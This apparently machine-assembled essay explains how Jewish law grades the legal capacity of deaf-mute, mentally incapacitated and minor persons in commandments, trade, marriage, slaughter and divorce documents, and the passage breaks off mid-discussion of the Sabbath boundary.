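# Deaf-mute, minor and mentally incapacitated persons in Jewish law: graded legal capacity and what it implies for artificial minds

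## Who the three are and what they are said to lack

Jewish law groups together three kinds of person: the *cheresh*, who neither hears nor speaks; the *shoteh*, who is of unsound mind; and the *katan*, the minor. The Sages, the rabbis of roughly the first five centuries of the common era, held that all three lack *da'at*, the understanding that gives an act legal effect. All three can own property, and whoever injures them must pay. But none of them is obligated to keep the commandments, and much of what they do has no legal force. In the nineteenth century, when schools began to teach deaf children in large numbers, rabbis disagreed about whether an educated deaf person still belonged in this group. The dispute was over whether the law requires speech for its own sake or only as a sign of a mind, a question that has come up again now that machines speak fluently.

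Halakha, Jewish religious law, covers prayer and food as well as marriage, sale and damages. It is based on the Torah, the five books of Moses. The Mishnah, compiled around the year 200, collects later rabbinic rulings and has a companion collection, the Tosefta. The Talmud combines the Mishnah with later rabbis' discussion of it. It exists in two versions, and the Babylonian Talmud carries more authority than the older Jerusalem Talmud. Later scholars condensed these discussions into codes arranged by subject, chiefly the twelfth-century *Mishneh Torah* of Maimonides and the sixteenth-century *Shulhan Arukh* of Joseph Karo.

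New questions go to a rabbi, whose written answer, called a responsum, usually concerns a real case. *The Status of the Ḥeresh and of Sign Language* (Barmash, 2011) is a modern example, though it addresses a general question. Rabbi Pamela Barmash begins with the status of deaf people who sign and whether signing may replace speech in ritual, works through the sources from the Mishnah onward, and ends with a ruling. A committee of Conservative Judaism's Rabbinical Assembly approved it by sixteen votes to none, but each rabbi in the movement keeps the authority to decide. No supreme court settles disagreements between responsa, so contradictory answers can coexist for generations.

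### Which deaf person the Sages meant

The definition of the cheresh comes from a law about farm produce. A farmer had to set aside a portion, the *terumah*, for the priests, and the act required intention. Mishnah Terumot opens by listing five people whose terumah does not count: the cheresh, the shoteh, the katan, someone who gives from produce that is not his, and a non-Jew who gives from an Israelite's produce. Under the next paragraph, in Sefaria's *Mishnah Terumot.1.3*, a cheresh who speaks but cannot hear should not give terumah, but his gift is valid if he does. The paragraph then gives the general rule that the cheresh of whom the Sages usually speak "neither hears nor speaks".

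The Hebrew word cheresh therefore has two meanings within a few lines. In ordinary usage it means anyone who is deaf, but in law it means someone who is deaf and does not speak. A deaf man who speaks should not separate terumah because he ought to hear himself say the blessing, as the fifteenth-century commentator Obadiah of Bartenura explains in *Mishnayos Terumos Perek 1 Mishnah 2*. Later in the same chapter the Sages apply the same rule to a mute who hears, a blind person, a drunk and someone who is naked. If any of these people separate terumah, the act is improper but valid, whereas terumah separated by the cheresh, the shoteh or the katan is not terumah at all. Bartenura also warns of exceptions to the legal usage, where "cheresh" includes a deaf person who speaks.

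One of his exceptions is the opening of the tractate Hagigah, where the Babylonian rabbis worked out what the definition implies. The Mishnah there lists people exempt from appearing at the Temple on the three pilgrimage festivals. Cheresh, shoteh and katan come first, followed by women, slaves, the lame, the blind, the sick and the old, among others. In the discussion, which Hadran's *Chagigah 2* prints with a translation, the rabbis begin by interpreting "cheresh" in light of the two terms listed with it. The shoteh and the katan are people without understanding, so the cheresh must be one too, and the word must therefore mean a person who neither hears nor speaks. According to an older teaching, someone who lacks only hearing or only speech is in all matters like a *pikeach*, a person of sound mind with full legal capacity.

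Another old teaching conflicts with this, because it exempts people who lack only hearing or only speech. Ravina (some credited Rava) answered by supplying words he thought were missing from the Mishnah. The festivals carried two duties, to appear at the Temple and to rejoice by eating sacrificial meat. On his reading, a deaf person who speaks, or a mute person who hears, owes the rejoicing but not the appearance. The cheresh in the strict sense, the shoteh and the katan owe neither, since they are exempt from every commandment in the Torah. Barmash points out that, unusually, the Sages went from a bodily condition to a general exemption only for the cheresh. Other disabilities release a person only from the duties they obstruct, so a blind man still owes the rest.

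A person with "full capacity" can still be restricted by rules about the body. Barmash reports that Maimonides barred anyone who cannot hear or cannot speak from testifying, even if his mind is sound, because a witness must testify aloud and hear the judges' warning.

The rabbis in Hagigah did not argue for the claim that someone who neither hears nor speaks lacks understanding. Their Hebrew rule gives only the two outward marks, and the words "and therefore his mind is not lucid" in Hadran's English are the translator's explanation. Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, wrote that the Sages took it as established that such a person is not one of understanding. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's *Halakhic Status of a Deaf Person who Cannot Speak*, a rabbinical school's guide to the sources, asks whether this means the Sages assessed deaf people or inherited a tradition. Rashi's wording fits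 either reading. He did explain that deaf people who speak are those who could hear until they had learned to talk and then went deaf.

In his commentary on Terumot, Maimonides explained that the Sages could use the word "deaf" for a person who is also mute because the deafness causes the muteness. A child deaf from the womb never hears how others speak. On this account, the child is mute because he has not learned to speak, not because he has a second impairment. The comment does not show that he must also lack understanding. Later rabbis drew very different conclusions from it.

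Translators have long rendered cheresh as "deaf-mute". Barmash grants that the term suits the historical sources, where both deafness and muteness matter, but she keeps the Hebrew word because the English one can offend. *Community and Culture*, a guide from the National Association of the Deaf, an American advocacy organisation, rejects "deaf-mute" as both inaccurate and offensive. Deaf people generally have working vocal cords but lack the hearing that speakers use to control their voices, and those who sign, lip-read or use their voices in other ways can communicate. The guide also objects to "deaf and dumb", because "dumb" came to mean both silent and stupid. The legal category makes the same link between silence and stupidity, and Barmash quotes a rabbi, David Feldman, who for that reason wanted the word cheresh itself removed from modern vocabulary.

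Older translations render shoteh as "imbecile", and Posen Library's *The Babylonian Talmud on Mental Impairment* describes the Hebrew as a brutal word that came to cover mental incapacity of any kind. The Talmud lists signs of a shoteh, such as spending the night in a graveyard. A katan is generally a boy under thirteen or a girl under twelve, and the Sages also looked for physical signs of puberty.

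### What depends on da'at

*Da'at* literally means knowledge, and Barmash glosses it as sound cognitive ability. In the tractate Yevamot, Rav Ashi examined the view of Rabbi Elazar, an early sage who thought the terumah of a cheresh doubtful rather than void. Rav Ashi asked whether Rabbi Elazar was certain that the mind of a cheresh was weak and unsure only whether it was clear, or whether he thought it weak and clouded, with lucid intervals. The Talmud leaves the question open. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah infers that a person of low intelligence could have da'at if he understood things clearly, which puts da'at closer to knowing what one is doing than to being intelligent.

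Barmash takes the passage more broadly, as evidence that the rabbis classed the cheresh with the shoteh because they could not tell what was going on in his mind. That is plausible as history, but the hesitation in Yevamot concerns Rabbi Elazar's opinion, which did not prevail, and the discussion in Hagigah shows no hesitation. Barmash's reading is also hard to reconcile with Rashi's "established". The early sources do prove that the classification had opponents from the start. In the Tosefta, Rabbi Yehuda accepts the terumah of a cheresh outright.

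Rashi's comment on the shoteh, reproduced in Sefaria's *ת"ר איזהו שוטה* ("Our Rabbis taught: who is a shoteh?"), lists three separate legal effects. The shoteh is exempt from the commandments, he is exempt from punishment, and his purchases and sales are invalid.

The first is obligation. Whoever lacks da'at owes no commandments, and someone who does not owe a duty cannot discharge it for others, so none of the three can blow the ram's horn for the congregation at the New Year. Exemption from a particular duty is much weaker evidence about a person's mind. Women, for example, are on the Hagigah list of those who need not appear at the Temple, and nobody there suggests that they lack da'at.

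The three differ in their capacity for legal acts, such as a sale, a betrothal or a gift of terumah, which change who owns what or who is married to whom. The Sages let the cheresh marry and deal in movable property by gesture, and they gave minors some powers as they grew older, but they made no such allowance for the shoteh.

*Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 8 Mishnah 4* states that an encounter with a cheresh, a shoteh or a katan is a bad one, because whoever injures them is liable, but they are exempt if they injure someone else. The same paragraph covers slaves and married women, who also pay nothing at the time. They are exempt because they have no money at their disposal, and the debt falls due if the slave goes free or the wife divorces. The Sages set no such later payment for the three who lack da'at.

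A person who wounds a shoteh owes damages because he has wounded a human being. In modern terms, the three lack legal capacity, the power to perform acts that the law recognises and to bear responsibility for them, but they have personhood, the standing of someone whose life and body the law protects as a human being's. The Sages did not use these terms, but their rules and the Torah's reflect the distinction. According to the passage of Exodus in Sefaria's *The Laws of Damages*, the owner of an ox that gores a minor faces the same rule as if it had gored an adult. Leviticus, which a source sheet on Sefaria sets beside the rulings on the cheresh, forbids insulting the deaf. One of the three may also own an ox, and *Mishnayos Bava Kamma Perek 4 Mishnah 4* has the court appoint a steward when such an ox gores another.

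The law can protect a person in this way and still exclude him harshly. A man whom it protects from assault but does not count toward the *minyan*, the quorum of ten for public prayer, has little part in communal life. Barmash writes that these texts dismay deaf readers.

### Biblical and rabbinic force

Halakha also ranks its rules by origin. Biblical rules come from the Torah as the Sages understood it, while rabbinic rules were enacted by the Sages themselves. When the two conflict, the biblical rule generally prevails. In cases of doubt, halakha requires strictness about biblical law but permits leniency about rabbinic law. Tzohar, an Israeli rabbinical organisation whose position appears in Hadran's *Does a deaf person have the halakhic status of חרש.ת today?*, relies on this leniency because most questions about a deaf person's status concern rabbinic law.

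Most of the partial powers exist only in rabbinic law, and marriage is the clearest case. A biblical marriage requires the da'at of those who contract it, so a cheresh cannot make one. But the Sages instituted a rabbinic form of marriage for him, which he can enter and end by gestures.

The difference in rank has practical effects. A priest's wife ordinarily eats from his terumah, but if she is deaf-mute, the marriage is only rabbinic. A passage of Talmud on Sefaria considers whether she may at least eat terumah from produce that owes it only by rabbinic decree. The Sages forbade this, for fear that her husband would go on to feed her the biblical kind. In Sefaria's *Steinsaltz on Mishneh Torah, Heave Offerings.6.4*, the modern commentator Adin Steinsaltz notes that if the woman's father gave her in marriage, the betrothal does have biblical force, because it depends on his da'at (understanding)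 and not on hers. She still may not eat the terumah, because the precaution applies to her as well.

### Two readings of the category

The cheresh could have been exempt because he did not hear or speak, or because he did not understand. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah separates "formalistic" from "realist-oriented" criteria, and the two lead to different law. On the formal reading, anyone with the fixed outward marks belongs to the category, whatever his mind is like. Maimonides ruled in this spirit that a husband who has become a cheresh cannot divorce by signs or in writing, "even though his mind is fine and clear". On the factual reading, the marks are evidence about the mind, and the category changes when the facts do. For example, according to a translator's note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Rosh Hashanah.3.10*, the deaf-mute was exempt because isolation from society kept him from learning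 his obligations, so one trained in sign language is no longer a deaf-mute in law.

The wording in Terumot favours the formal reading, since it consists of two observable marks. The comparison with minors also favours it, since a gifted eleven-year-old remains a katan and no court examines whether she understands contracts. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah explains that criteria of this sort are usual in halakha, and that they give people clear rules and spare judges from assessing each case afresh. The reasoning in Hagigah supports the opposite reading, because the rabbis there began with the absence of understanding and used it to work out which deaf person the Mishnah meant. If the mind were irrelevant, the comparison with the shoteh would serve no purpose.

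A defender of the formal reading can accept all of that. Lawmakers often choose a crude criterion for a good reason, and the criterion then binds even where the reason doesn't apply. Both sides can therefore agree that the category exists because of da'at but disagree about whether a rabbi may check that reason against the individual case. Rashi's comment is pivotal because what the Sages "established" could be either a finding about the deaf people of their time, which better evidence can overturn, or a rule that applies regardless of evidence about a particular deaf person.

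The comparison with minors is also weaker than it looks, because childhood ends on its own. A rule that ignores individual ability holds back a precocious child for a few years at most, but a deaf person who never speaks would remain a cheresh for life. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah attributes the pressure for change to the discovery that intelligence is normal among deaf people as a class, rather than exceptional. A rabbi persuaded of that could keep ruling by class and move deaf people out of the category without examining each individual.

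## What each of the three may do

Jewish law usually treats the cheresh, the shoteh and the katan as one group, but the rabbis of the Talmud had to rank them to answer a question about the Sabbath. On the Sabbath, a Jew may not carry anything four cubits, about two metres, through a public place. If a man is still on the road with his purse when the Sabbath begins at nightfall on Friday, the Mishnah's rule is that he hands it to a non-Jew or, if none is with him, puts it on his donkey. The rabbis asked what he should do if his companions are a cheresh, a shoteh or a katan.

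Letting a traveller hand his purse to a non-Jew on the Sabbath is a concession, since a Jew may not ordinarily have a non-Jew work for him that day. According to tractate Shabbat of the *Babylonian Talmud*, the Sages knew that nobody restrains himself when his own money is at stake. A traveller with no permitted way to save his purse would carry it himself and break biblical law, so the Sages let him break a rabbinic rule instead. Rava limited the concession to a man's own purse, so it does not cover lost property he finds on the way unless he picked it up before the Sabbath.

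The non-Jew comes before the donkey because a Jew must let his animal rest on the Sabbath but has no duty to see that a non-Jew rests. The donkey comes before the cheresh, the shoteh and the katan, and the only reason in the Talmud is that they are human and it is not. Rabbi Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the eighteenth-century founder of the Chabad movement, wrote his own version of the *Shulhan Arukh* with the reasons added. In *Section 266*, on travellers still on the road when the Sabbath begins, he explains that the three belong to a kind that includes people obligated to keep the commandments, so a traveller who gave one of them the purse might go on to give it to an ordinary Jew. Even a shoteh who understands nothing comes after the donkey because he is human.

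Karo rules on the three themselves in a passage of the *Shulhan Arukh* that Yeshivat Chovevei Torah translates. The shoteh carries the purse rather than the cheresh, because the shoteh has no da'at at all, and rather than the minor, because the minor will one day have da'at. Shneur Zalman adds that the cheresh has a little understanding and could pass for a pikeach, while the shoteh lacks understanding and will never gain it.

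The rabbis of the Talmud could not settle whether a traveller should give his purse to a cheresh or a minor to carry on the Sabbath. If Rabbi Elazar was right that the cheresh might have da'at, the minor had to carry it. On the majority's view, there was an argument against each choice. The minor will grow up to be bound by the commandments and should not get used to breaking the Sabbath, as the translation on Sefaria explains. But the cheresh looks like a competent adult, and people who saw him with the purse might conclude that any adult may carry one. Some rabbis chose the cheresh and others the minor. Karo ruled that the traveller may give it to either.

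Hadran's short summary *Shabbat 153* lists the options as "non-Jew, donkey, imbecile, deaf-mute, minor", which a reader could take for a complete ranking with the cheresh ahead of the minor. One of the two opinions in the Talmud supports that order, but Karo did not adopt it. The *Be'ur Halachah*, Israel Meir Kagan's commentary on this part of the code, prefers the cheresh when the minor is the traveller's own son, because a father must train his son in the commandments. Shneur Zalman allowed the father to use even his own son, reasoning that the duty to train a child is only rabbinic and that the Sages suspended it here to keep the father from a biblical offence.

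Carrying breaks biblical law only if the same person lifts the object, carries it and sets it down. The traveller must therefore load the purse onto his companion while the companion is already walking, and take it back before the companion stops. The same method works for the donkey, though the owner may not direct it, even by voice, while it carries the purse, according to OU Torah's *783. How Can a Traveler Transport His Valuables?*, a paraphrase of Maimonides.

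With the donkey, this method keeps the owner from breaching his duty to let his animal rest. He has no such duty toward the cheresh, the shoteh or the minor, who are exempt from the Sabbath laws. But biblical law forbids him to feed them forbidden food with his own hands, and Shneur Zalman held that giving them a purse to carry on the Sabbath is equivalent, even if he gives it to them on Friday afternoon. Karo recorded the precaution as the opinion of some authorities. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah observes that it slightly softens the exclusion of the three from the law, because others may not make them do what is forbidden even though they themselves cannot sin.

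Only a traveller without any of these companions may carry the purse himself, in stretches of less than four cubits. The Sages were reluctant to reveal this option because they feared people would walk too far.

### Buying and selling

Although the shoteh is the first choice to carry the purse, he has the least power to trade. Maimonides states at the start of a chapter on sales, translated on Sefaria, that biblical law lets none of the three buy or sell. The Sages allowed the cheresh and the minor to trade so that they could make a living. Without this enactment, Maimonides explains, nobody would sell to a minor or buy from him. The Mishnah quoted in Sefaria's *Intent of the Seller and the Purchaser* lists the cheresh's use of gestures among the enactments "for the betterment of the world". A shoteh cannot trade at all, and the court appoints a guardian for him, as it does for minors.

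The permission covers movable goods but not land. A cheresh's deals are binding only after the court has tested him many times and considered the matter carefully. A minor must show that he understands how buying and selling work. Maimonides remarked that some children understand this at seven and others still do not at thirteen. So a court examines a gifted child's understanding of business when she sells movable goods, but never to decide whether she must keep the commandments. This makes the minor a weaker precedent for the formal reading, because the Sages were willing to assess children individually when trade required it.

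Da'at does not explain every detail of these rules. Maimonides places the same limits on a deaf man who speaks, although most of the law treats such a man as a pikeach, a legally competent person. A mute who hears can sell even land if he passes the test that courts use for divorces or writes his instructions by hand. Rabbi Baruch Fried, a rabbinical judge, finds the same distinction in the *Shulhan Arukh* in his lecture *Katan Part 4*. No one thought that a deaf man who speaks had a defective mind, and Maimonides gives no reason for restricting him. Maimonides may have worried that a man who cannot hear the other party is easy to cheat, but that is a guess.

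Several rules favour the minor. Payment alone does not complete a sale of goods, because the buyer must also draw them into his possession. An adult who backs out after payment incurs a formal curse from the court. Maimonides exempted a minor who backs out, but not an adult who backs out on a minor. A minor who buys land, pays for it and takes possession may keep it, though he could not sell it. The law lets people confer a benefit on someone who is absent but not impose a loss on him, and Maimonides treated the minor as if he were absent.

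The rules on pricing errors are the same for a minor as for an adult. An error of less than a sixth stands, an error of exactly a sixth must be refunded, and a larger error cancels the sale. If the minor has a guardian, even his deals in movable goods are void unless the guardian approves them.

### Marriage by gesture

The Sages also let the cheresh marry, a power they withheld from the minor boy and the shoteh. In Yevamot, as translated on Sefaria, Rami bar Hama asked why the Sages had created marriage by gesture for deaf-mutes but no marriage for people of unsound mind. He cited a teaching about the widow of a shoteh or a minor. Under biblical law, when a man dies childless, his brother must marry the widow or release her in a ceremony called *halitza*. The widow of a shoteh or a minor needs neither, because the law never regarded her as married.

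The rabbis recognized the marriage of a deaf-mute but not that of a shoteh (a mentally incapacitated person). They reasoned that a deaf-mute's marriage can last, but that nobody can live with a shoteh, any more than they could live in a basket with a snake. The comparison is cruel. It concerns whether the couple can share a household, though the rabbis could have argued instead that a shoteh does not understand what marriage is.

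The rabbis gave a different reason for excluding the minor boy from rabbinic marriage. He will be able to contract a full biblical marriage when he grows up, so he does not need a lesser one now. They assumed that the cheresh would never be able to. A minor girl will also grow up, but the rabbis did create a rabbinic marriage for her, which her mother and brothers could arrange. They explained that this was to protect her from being treated as ownerless property, and they gave that danger more weight than the argument that she could wait.

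A girl married in this way could later end the marriage by declaring that she refused her husband. A deaf-mute woman could not, although her marriage was also rabbinic. The rabbis withheld this right because they feared that men would otherwise avoid marrying her, a reason unrelated to her understanding.

The rabbinic marriage is too weak to prevent a betrothal to another man. Maimonides writes, in a Hebrew passage on Sefaria, that if a hearing man (*pikeach*) betroths the hearing wife of a deaf-mute, the betrothal takes full effect. The second man must give her a *get*, the bill of divorce that a husband gives of his own will, and she may then go back to her deaf husband.

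Rabbi Abraham ben David, a contemporary critic of Maimonides, called this last step an error because people might think the deaf man had divorced her before the other man married her. The deaf man would then appear to be taking back a divorced wife after her marriage to someone else, which the Torah forbids. Both scholars accepted that the second betrothal was valid. If the first husband is a shoteh, she has no marriage to go back to, since Maimonides recognised no betrothal by a shoteh under biblical or rabbinic law.

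In the Mishnah's harder cases, the rules harm other women. Suppose a deaf-mute and his hearing brother marry two hearing sisters, and the hearing brother dies childless. If the deaf brother's marriage had biblical force, the widow would be free of any bond to him because she would be his wife's sister. But his marriage is only rabbinic, and the widow's biblical bond to him overrides it, so he must divorce his wife. He still cannot marry the widow, because rabbinic law treats her as his former wife's sister, and as a cheresh he cannot perform *halitza* to release her, which leaves her with no remedy. He could have married her if the Sages had never recognised his marriage.

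If the two wives are not related, the deaf brother marries the widow but can never divorce her, because the marriage has biblical force and a divorce by gestures cannot end it.

### Injury and found property

Sefaria's *Rav Shmuel b. Abba* quotes a rule on injury that applies equally to all three. Others must pay for hurting them, but they pay nothing for the harm they do, so a person injured by a shoteh bears the loss.

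Fried explains that someone so drunk that he does not know what he is doing counts as a shoteh, so his transactions are void and he is exempt from the commandments. He must still pay for any damage he causes, because he should not have drunk so much, unless he was fulfilling a commandment by drinking, as on the festival of Purim. Lack of da'at therefore does not excuse a person from paying for damage if he is to blame for the lack.

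A person acquires an ownerless object by picking it up, but under biblical law this requires da'at. A shoteh who picked up a coin would therefore not own it, and a passer-by could take it from him. The Mishnah in tractate Gittin treats taking a found object from any of the three as robbery "for the sake of peace". Rabbi Yose called it outright robbery, which the rabbis of the Talmud took to mean that a court would make the taker return the object, though still under rabbinic law.

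Nefesh, an association of Orthodox mental-health professionals, explains the rule as a way to protect vulnerable people from financial abuse. The Mishnah's phrase suggests that the Sages also wanted to prevent quarrels. When two competent people lift a find together, they share it because each acts partly on the other's behalf. A deaf-mute cannot act for anyone else, but the Sages let two deaf-mutes who lift a find together share it anyway, so that they would not fight.

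The shoteh has this protection even though he can neither trade nor marry. Trading would require him to judge what he was buying, and marrying would require him to live with someone, but keeping a coin only requires other people to leave it alone.

### The stages of childhood

In tractate Gittin, Rava distinguished three stages by which a minor gains legal powers. A child who throws away a pebble and keeps a nut can acquire things for himself but not for others. An older child can buy and sell movable goods. A child close to majority can make vows and dedicate property to the Temple.

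The rabbis in Gittin proposed several ages for the second stage: six or seven, seven or eight, and nine or ten. They decided that these did not conflict, because the right age depends on how sharp the child is. Maimonides ruled that a child under six could not make a valid sale or gift, however clever he was. From six onward, his transactions were valid if he understood trade.

Vows follow a stricter timetable, under which the individual child's understanding counts for only one year. According to the Mishnah in tractate Niddah, the Sages examined a girl's vows during the year after she turned eleven, and a boy's during the year after he turned twelve, to find out whether the child knew to whom the vow was addressed. A vow made before that year is void even if the child says that he knows, and a vow made after it is binding even if he says that he does not.

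Once a person reaches majority, his sales of movable goods are binding even if he doesn't understand business. But a new adult can sell a field he bought only if he understands trade, and he cannot sell inherited land until he is twenty. Maimonides explained that a young man is attracted by money and does not yet know the ways of the world, so he might sell the family's land too cheaply.

A young man who sells inherited land before he turns twenty can reclaim it from the buyer, along with the value of any produce the buyer has consumed. Maimonides's teachers let him do so even after twenty, but Maimonides held that he loses the right if he reaches twenty and does not protest. The Sages restricted sales because they expected young people to make mistakes in them. A young man may give the land away before twenty, because the Sages assumed that he would do so only if he had received some great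 benefit, and such gifts were rare.

Children also begin to keep the commandments before they are obligated to. The Sages required parents to train their children, and the starting age depends on the commandment. A boy who knows how to wave a palm branch at the festival of Sukkot should do so, and a father begins to teach his son Torah when the boy can talk. Two groups of early sages disagreed about when a boy should first go up to the Temple. The school of Shammai thought he should go once he could ride on his father's shoulders, and the school of Hillel thought he should go once he could walk holding his father's hand.

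Biblical duties begin only at majority, however well trained the child is. A ten-year-old who knows the prayers better than his father still cannot fulfill a biblical duty on his father's behalf.

### Understanding, need and expected capacity

| Matter | Cheresh | Shoteh | Katan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commandments | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, but parents must train the child |
| Carrying the traveller's purse | Only if no shoteh is present | Before the other two | Only if no shoteh is present |
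| Trade in movable goods | Valid by gesture, after testing | Void; a guardian acts for him | Void under six; then valid if the child understands trade |
| Sale of land | Void | Void | Void |
| Marriage | Rabbinic, by gesture | None | None for a boy; a girl's family can arrange one |
| Injuries suffered | The offender pays | The offender pays | The offender pays |
| Injuries caused | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
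| Found property | Protected by rabbinic law | Protected by rabbinic law | Protected by rabbinic law |

Understanding alone does not set these grades, because the order changes from row to row. The shoteh, who understands least, ranks lowest in trade. But a twelve-year-old boy who understands business perfectly cannot marry, while a cheresh with only a little understanding can. Understanding also does not explain why a minor who has passed the test can sell a valuable jewel but not a small field.

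Need explains more of the rules. The Sages allowed trade for the sake of a livelihood and the girl's marriage for her safety. A shoteh also needs to eat, but they gave him a guardian instead of letting him trade, which suggests that need justified a power only where the person could use it without ruining himself. The rule on land also fits this account, since a minor can support himself by dealing in goods but could lose his main source of income by selling a field.

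The expectation that a person will gain capacity matters mainly for the minor. It counts against giving him the purse, because he will one day have to keep the Sabbath, and it is why he has to wait to marry. It carries less weight when waiting is dangerous, as the marriage of a minor girl shows. By contrast, the rabbis let the cheresh marry by gesture because they expected him never to qualify for a biblical marriage.

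This last argument assumes that someone who neither hears nor speaks will never gain full da'at. If education could give a deaf child that understanding, the child would resemble a minor more than a shoteh, and the Talmud's reason for a separate, weaker marriage would no longer apply.

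## Acts done under supervision or for someone else

The rules on trade and marriage concern a person's own affairs, but the rabbis also had to decide what happens when other people rely on something that a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor has done. They often accepted the work but wanted a competent person involved, whose role varied from case to case. For example, a shoteh cannot validly buy even a loaf of bread, but if he slaughters a cow while competent people watch, any Jew may eat the meat.

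### Slaughter

Jewish law permits meat only if the animal was killed by a particular cut across the throat. The tractate Hullin opens by allowing everyone to slaughter except the cheresh, the shoteh and the katan, "lest they ruin" the slaughter. *Mishnayos Chullin Perek 1 Mishnah 1* adds that their slaughter is valid if others watched. An animal slaughtered by a non-Jew counts as a carcass, and the passage gives no exception.

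The Sages feared technical faults in the slaughter. According to a passage on Sefaria, the slaughterer might pause during the cut, press the knife down, or push it underneath the windpipe or gullet. A bystander who knows the rules can see whether any of this happened. Rava, however, inferred from the Mishnah's wording, "lest they ruin" rather than "lest they ruined", that nobody should hand an animal to a deaf-mute, minor or mentally incapacitated person in the first place.

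Since the three have no intention that counts in law, the rabbis then asked which early sage held that slaughter needs none. Rava named Rabbi Natan, who accepted the slaughter when a man threw a knife to stick it in a wall and it cut an animal's throat in the proper manner on its way. The other Sages rejected it, but Oshaya, who handed down the dispute, added that the law follows Rabbi Natan. Someone objected that the blade must move back and forth, and the rabbis answered that this knife bounced off the wall and cut again on its return. If a knife that nobody aimed at the animal can produce permitted meat, the slaughterer's state of mind cannot matter, and the people watching him only confirm that he cut correctly. The rule for Temple offerings was stricter, and Shmuel and Rav Huna agreed that an offering is disqualified if the slaughterer did not mean to slaughter at all.

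The Torah forbids slaughtering an animal and its young on the same day. The Sages disagreed about whether it counted as slaughter if a minor killed the mother with nobody watching. Rabbi Meir held that it did not, so the owner may slaughter the young that day, and anyone who eats the mother's meat is liable to lashes, as for eating a carcass. The other Sages treated the case as doubtful. They forbade eating the meat and slaughtering the young that day, but did not impose lashes for slaughtering the young.

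In the discussion on Sefaria, Rabbi Ami explained Rabbi Meir's view by saying that the three bungle most of what they do. This is a factual claim about skill, and nobody in the passage offers evidence for it. An early teaching about deaf brothers who handled ritually pure food in Jerusalem is evidence against it. Either Rav Pappa or Rav Huna son of Rav Yehoshua objected that Rabbi Meir did not need so strong a claim. An animal is forbidden until someone has slaughtered it properly, so it would stay forbidden even if the three bungled only a minority of cuts.

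Later authorities disagreed about which deaf people need a watcher. Dafyomi.co.il's *Perek Ha'Kol Shochtin*, an outline of the chapter, reports that Maimonides and Asher ben Jehiel took "cheresh" here in its usual legal sense, a person who neither hears nor speaks, while two other medieval works applied it to any deaf person, even one who speaks. A lack of da'at cannot easily explain the wider rule, since a deaf person who speaks is normally considered legally competent (a pikeach).

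### Action but not intention

The general rule that the three "have action" but do not "have thought" comes from the laws of ritual impurity. A nutshell can become impure only once it counts as a vessel. An adult can make it one by deciding to measure with it, but a child's decision has no effect. Under the Mishnah quoted on Sefaria, children do make a vessel if they hollow out an acorn, a pomegranate or a nut to measure dirt, or fix the shell to a pair of scales.

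The Mishnah's second case concerns dew on produce, which can become impure only after liquid has wet it with its owner's approval. If a man takes his produce up to the roof to keep insects off it and dew falls, the dew makes it susceptible to impurity only if he wanted the dew. If a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor took it up, the dew does not have this effect even if he wanted it. Rabbi Yohanan limited this rule to a minor who left the produce lying as it was. If the minor turned it over, he showed that he wanted the dew on it, and his wish counts.

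Rabbi Yohanan also asked how much force such a wish has. Suppose a minor leads an animal from the south of the Temple courtyard to the north, where burnt offerings had to be slaughtered, and slaughters it there. He may have moved it because he meant it as a burnt offering, or because he found no room in the south. The discussion on Sefaria concludes that an action by a deaf-mute, minor or mentally incapacitated person is effective even in biblical law, a thought alone is ineffective even in rabbinic law, and a thought that shows in the action is effective in rabbinic law but not in biblical law. OU Torah's *Is a Minor Capable of Effecting a Halachik Status That Requires Kavanna?* adds that if the minor had also announced his intention, the offering would definitely be valid.

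The rule about dew covers a child who "intended" the dew to fall, so the Sages did not deny that children have intentions. They may have relied on what they could see because they could not verify what went on in a child's mind. That would explain why turning the produce over matters, but not why an intention that everyone can see still lacks biblical force. Either the Sages thought that conduct is never sufficient proof of intention (the boy might really have found the south side full), or they held that a minor's intention is too weak for biblical law however clearly he shows it. The choice between these readings mattered in the twentieth century, when rabbis used the idea that actions can show intention to count a deaf man in a minyan.

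### Writing a get

Anyone may write a get, including a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor. A wife may even write her own get and give it to her husband to hand back to her. The Mishnah's reason, as given in Sefaria's *Dinei HaGet*, is that the document gets its force from the people who sign it.

The Sages learned from the phrase "and he writes her" in Deuteronomy that a get must be written for one particular woman. A document that a scribe copied out for practice does not qualify, even if it has the right names on it. This makes it hard to see how someone whose intentions do not count can write a get for her sake. Hadran's *Gittin 23* contains three answers.

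Rav Huna said that the Mishnah refers to a writer with an adult standing over him. Rav Nahman objected that a non-Jew should then be able to write a get with a Jew standing over him, yet an early teaching disqualifies him. Rav Huna replied that a non-Jew acts on his own mind. Competence is a disadvantage here, because the supervisor can direct a child's writing but not that of an adult with his own purposes. Rav Nahman later withdrew the objection because he concluded that the Mishnah bars a non-Jew only from delivering a get.

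Shmuel answered that the three may write only the standard wording of a get. A competent scribe must fill in the essential part, which contains the names, the date and the declaration that the woman is free to marry any man. According to one report of Rabbi Yohanan's view, the writing needs no particular intention, because only the signing must be done for the wife's sake. This follows Rabbi Meir, who would accept a get that the husband found in a rubbish heap with the right names already on it, if he had witnesses sign it for his wife.

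On Shmuel's or Rabbi Yohanan's account, a supervisor could only check the text, much as an onlooker checks the cut in slaughter. Rav Huna's account requires him to do more. The Aramaic states only that an adult stood there, but the older English translation of the *Babylonian Talmud* adds in brackets that he tells the writer what purpose to write for. The adult may be supplying the intention himself, while the child only does the writing. Or the intention may be the child's, with the adult only giving the child a purpose and making sure the child keeps to it.

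Rav Huna's reply about the non-Jew fits either reading. The first reading fits Rabbi Yohanan's grades better, because a verse requires writing for her sake, and a minor's own intention lacks biblical force even when his actions show it. But if only the adult's intention mattered, it is not clear why a non-Jewish scribe's private purposes would be a problem.

### Food for the Sabbath boundary

On the Sabbath a Jew may walk 2,000 cubits, about a kilometre, beyond the place where he is spending the day. *Rif Eruvin 15a* (2005), a translation from Isaac Alfasi's medieval digest of the Talmud, gives the distance between two houses that are two such limits apart as 4,000 cubits. Someone who needs to go further in one direction can have food, called an *eruv*, set down at a chosen spot before the Sabbath begins. That spot becomes his legal residence for the day, and he measures his 2,000 cubits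 from there.

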